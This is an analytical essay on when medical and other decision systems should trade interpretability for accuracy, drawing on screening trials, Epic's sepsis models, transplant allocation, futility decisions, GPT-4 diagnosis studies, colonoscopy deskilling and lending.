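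A trial in one country can't show that its results hold everywhere. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that MASAI tested a single AI system with one type of machine and fairly experienced readers (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026). England has now begun a larger trial, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026), and the health service will change its procedure only if AI proves as safe and effective as current practice.

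Software updates raise the same problem on a smaller scale. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, on Norwegian images, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. A programme can run this kind of check on stored images before each update without understanding how either version works.

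### Predicting the shapes of proteins

AlphaFold is an easier case for giving up interpretability, because no interpretable model comes close to its accuracy, experiments can check its predictions, and nobody is entitled to an explanation of them. A chemist who designs a drug around a wrong prediction will usually discover the error in the laboratory, long before any patient takes the drug.

AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and laboratories will only ever test a small fraction of them. The case for giving up interpretability is therefore stronger for a scientist who needs a few structures and can check them than for one who runs statistics over millions of unchecked predictions, where a systematic error could shape the result without anybody noticing.

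Grote and Buchholz suggest that the loss of scientific understanding may be temporary. Researchers can use an opaque model to make the breakthrough, then work out which of its parts matter and distil it into a simpler model. Grote and Buchholz admit that nobody has tried this on AlphaFold and that it would probably be difficult.

### Warnings about sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delayed treatment makes it deadlier. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning model from Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when outsiders tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 such stays, about 66 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them and miss 44, while giving about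 159 false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs elsewhere from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The sepsis model that failed was simple. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a penalized regression, a type of linear model, with the same fixed weights in every hospital. It was a black box mainly because it was proprietary. Publishing the weights might have helped outsiders spot a problem sooner, but a nurse who read them still couldn't have known that the model was missing two-thirds of cases, because she sees one patient at a time.

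The second version of Epic's sepsis model is harder to interpret because it is a collection of boosted trees, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Local training and a newer definition of sepsis may explain the improvement just as well as the extra complexity does. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received many alerts, most of them false. The model also uses the drugs a patient has received. If a doctor has already given antibiotics because she suspects sepsis, she learns little from an alert based partly on that treatment.

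Duke University Hospital in North Carolina took another approach with Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system it introduced in 2018. Specialist nurses watch the risk scores, look through the records of high-risk patients and phone the emergency doctor, who decides on treatment. The developers made little attempt to explain individual predictions. Instead, they involved nurses and doctors in the design, tested the system on the hospital's own patients and asked staff for feedback.

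Having a nurse filter the alerts seems sensible when a model gives many false ones, and it adds bedside knowledge without requiring anyone to follow the calculation. But staff acceptance isn't evidence that fewer patients die. The two systems also differ in too many ways to prove that staff involvement explains the contrast between them.

Sepsis is a harder case than breast screening. Doctors and nurses know things about the patient that the model doesn't, and prompt treatment makes it hard to tell whether a warning was right. A hospital should use a black box here only if it has tested the model on its own patients and keeps measuring missed cases and false alarms. If it can't do that, a readable score isn't a safe alternative, because a simple formula can fail just as badly, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

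### Scarce treatment and futile treatment

For the past two decades, most countries have ranked people waiting for a liver with a formula called MELD, which uses three blood measurements to estimate who will die soonest without a transplant. Rueda and colleagues explain that Britain replaced MELD with a system of 28 variables, seven about the donor and 21 about the patient, meant to give each liver to the patient in whom it will last longest. The new formula is longer, but each variable still has a known weight. Neural networks could be more accurate still, but they would hide those weights.

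A transplant service should therefore compare a network's accuracy with that of the 28-variable formula. A network that beats only the three-variable formula might do so because it uses extra information, which an interpretable model can use too.

Rueda and colleagues also distinguish deciding the order in which patients are treated from refusing treatment. If three livers are available for three compatible patients, they think accuracy may matter more, because every patient will get one. If a fourth patient will go without, she has a stronger claim to be told why. The distinction is useful but not always clear, since a patient at the end of a queue for intensive care may die before her turn.

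When doctors call further treatment futile, they may mean that it is very unlikely to work or that the life it would preserve would be too poor (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*). A model could estimate the chance of survival, but it can't determine whether 1% is too low. Some patients reasonably want a small chance when the alternative is certain death.

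The estimate may also be wrong in a way that no ordinary test would reveal. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients with some condition would survive with full treatment. Doctors think the outlook is hopeless and stop treating 80 of the 100, who all die. Two of the other 20 survive. The records show a survival rate of 2%, and a model that learns from them will support stopping treatment even more often. Prince and colleagues call this the problem of self-fulfilling prophecies.

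An interpretable model would learn the same 2%. Someone reading the model might ask where the figure came from, but correcting it requires estimating survival from patients who received full treatment, adjusting for how they differed from the rest. Until a hospital has done that, it should give little weight to either kind of model.

Prince and colleagues are more hopeful about other uses. Relatives who speak for an unconscious patient get her wishes wrong in a third to a half of cases, and a model trained on her own writings and choices might do better, though no such model exists yet. Prince and colleagues also observe that doctors already make futility judgements in subjective and opaque ways, which is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal committee. Still, relatives who hear that treatment will stop have a strong claim to be told why. If the reason is that the patient wouldn't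 have wanted to go on, they need evidence they can recognise, such as what she once wrote to a friend, and not only a model's prediction.

### Language models that advise doctors

The gap between language models and interpretable models is largest in open-ended diagnosis, which no interpretable model can do. The evidence that language models' advice helps doctors is much weaker. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six written cases. Some of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, and experts scored everyone's reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4.

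| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% |
| Doctors who could also use GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance, though the trial can't rule out a benefit of up to 8 points. GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure any of this.

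The written cases probably made GPT-4 look better against the doctors than it would in practice. Somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, decided what was relevant and written it down, so GPT-4 had the same information as the doctors. On a ward, a doctor can also see that a patient is frightened of her husband or hasn't been taking her tablets. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far stronger.

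Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the danger of wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course. Half of them saw suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less well than the others. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert, which suggests the problem isn't unique to AI.

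Sánchez offers a possible explanation for the difference between screening and diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. If so, models should offer advice that doctors can verify quickly, such as a test that would separate two diagnoses or a link to the guideline that applies. The model itself could remain a black box. This is only a hypothesis, and the trials so far don't justify relying on language models to improve doctors' diagnoses.

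### Whether the person should give way too

When a strong model does better alone than with a person, as GPT-4 did in scoring 92% alone and 76% with a doctor, it is reasonable to ask what the person adds. For some narrow tasks, people have already decided that the model can work without a specialist. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, a system working alone detected 87.2% of eye disease cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the FDA. Further examination can correct its false alarms, and because the disease develops slowly, regular screening gives another chance to catch cases it missed.

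Emergency dispatch may be another case where interpretability should give way. Hildt reports that the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, though the model missed fewer. The dispatchers heard the same calls as the model and had little to add, so the emergency service could let an alert automatically start a short set of questions to the caller. Sending an ambulance automatically would be riskier, because false alerts could take ambulances away from people who need them.

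One reason to keep a person in charge is responsibility. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 people in one part of Britain's health service. Clinicians felt they would be liable in the end, even though they relied on AI they couldn't question. That is a good reason to settle who answers for mistakes, but a poor one for keeping a doctor in charge when she can't check the advice, because her signature gives people someone to blame without making the patient safer. The hospital or the developer could accept responsibility instead, as hospitals already do for much of their equipment.

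Rare failures are a better reason to have a doctor review the model's answers. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a condition that the model always gets wrong, and the doctor would catch the error 60% of the time. Her review prevents 0.6 errors per 1,000 patients. If she also overrules 10 correct answers per 1,000, the review does more harm than good unless the rare error is at least about 17 times as serious as the errors she introduces. It sometimes is, for example when the rare condition is fatal and her errors only lead to an extra blood test. The review would be much more useful if the hospital could direct her to unusual patients and leave the rest to the model.

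Other failures are rare because they come from sudden changes that affect everyone, such as a laboratory changing its units. Individual doctors may not notice these failures, just as they didn't notice how badly the first Epic model performed. A team that monitors figures for the whole hospital has a better chance, so removing people from individual decisions increases the need for people to monitor the system.

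Doctors may also lose the skills they would need if the AI failed. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before they started using it, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

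That would be a serious loss, but the study is weak evidence that AI caused it. As Sánchez objects, the doctors weren't randomly assigned, the periods were short, and changes in patients or season between them may have affected the results. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment for some of these differences, but the adjustment can't account for unrecorded ones, such as doctors choosing to use AI for the patients they were most worried about. The study also can't show whether the loss lasts or happens in other specialties.

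Even if the loss is real, AI could still be worth using. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another with 1,058 patients, from 20.3% to 29.1%. With gains of that size and a six-point loss, patients would do worse overall only if AI went unused in well over half of examinations. This estimate is rough because doctors who have lost some skill may also get less out of the AI, and many of the extra adenomas were very small. But it suggests that hospitals could keep using AI and should limit the loss of skill, for instance by having doctors do some examinations without AI and recording the results. Nobody has shown that an interpretable model would protect doctors' skills better.

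A model should therefore decide alone only in narrow tasks where a trial has shown that it does better alone, later checks catch most of its errors, and somebody has accepted responsibility. Six written cases are not enough evidence to include open-ended diagnosis. A doctor making a diagnosis also gathers the facts, and no trial described here has tested a model that gathers them alone.

### When accuracy should give way

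Sometimes the less accurate model is the better choice, most clearly when the measure of accuracy is flawed. For example, correcting what the pneumonia model had learned about asthma would have made it safer for deciding admissions but lowered its accuracy score.

The same reasoning applies in a weaker form to courts. Suppose a black-box model predicted rearrest two percentage points more accurately than the rule list based on age and past offences. Since rearrest also depends on where the police patrol, two points may mean little or no improvement in predicting crime. The defendant would also lose the ability to check the three facts that decide his score.

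In lending, giving applicants reasons for a refusal can correct enough mistakes to offset a small loss of accuracy. Suppose an interpretable model makes five more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than a black box, and refuses 200 of them. If 3% of those refusals rest on wrong records, and the reasons allow the applicants to spot the errors and have them fixed, the lender corrects six decisions. The benefit depends on people appealing, and a lender could get some of it from a black box by showing applicants their data. But when the accuracy gap is this small, the legal risk of a black box is hard to justify.

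There is a limit to how much accuracy should be given up for interpretability. If the interpretable model made 50 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions, many people would be wrongly refused a loan or given one they couldn't repay so that others could have clearer reasons. When the accuracy gap is large and the black box can't be checked properly or can't give adequate reasons, the best choice may be to use neither model and leave the decision to people, as long as they do better than the interpretable model.

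### Using both kinds of model

A hospital can also use an interpretable model, such as a points score, for most patients and a black box for those whose scores are close to the warning threshold. If 300 of every 1,000 patients score close to the threshold, the hospital would use the black box for those 300 and the points score for the other 700.

| Patients | Points score right | Black box right |
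|---|---|---|
| 700 clear cases | 630 | 634 |
| 300 borderline cases | 177 | 207 |
| All 1,000 | 807 | 841 |

Using the score for clear cases and the black box for borderline ones gives 837 correct predictions, only four fewer than the black box alone, and staff can follow the calculation for 70% of patients. This works because the black box's advantage is concentrated in the borderline cases. If the advantage were spread evenly, using the black box for 30% of patients would close only about 30% of the accuracy gap between the two models, so the hospital has to check first where the advantage falls in its own data.

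The drawback is that doctors get the opaque advice where they are most likely to want reasons. The staff Nouis and colleagues interviewed found black boxes hardest to trust in rare or complex cases. In MASAI, by contrast, a second radiologist read the examinations that the AI scored as most suspicious. A hospital with enough staff could likewise ask a senior doctor to see the 300 borderline patients, and show her the black box's prediction only after she has made her own.

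A lender has to be more careful with such a design. It might let an interpretable model approve the clear cases, then use a black box to approve some of the people the first model would refuse. Nobody is worse off than under the interpretable model alone, but some applicants are now rejected by both models, and the lender can use the interpretable model to explain only the first rejection. If the lender uses the black box to refuse anyone, even in this indirect way, it still has to find out why the black box rejected them.
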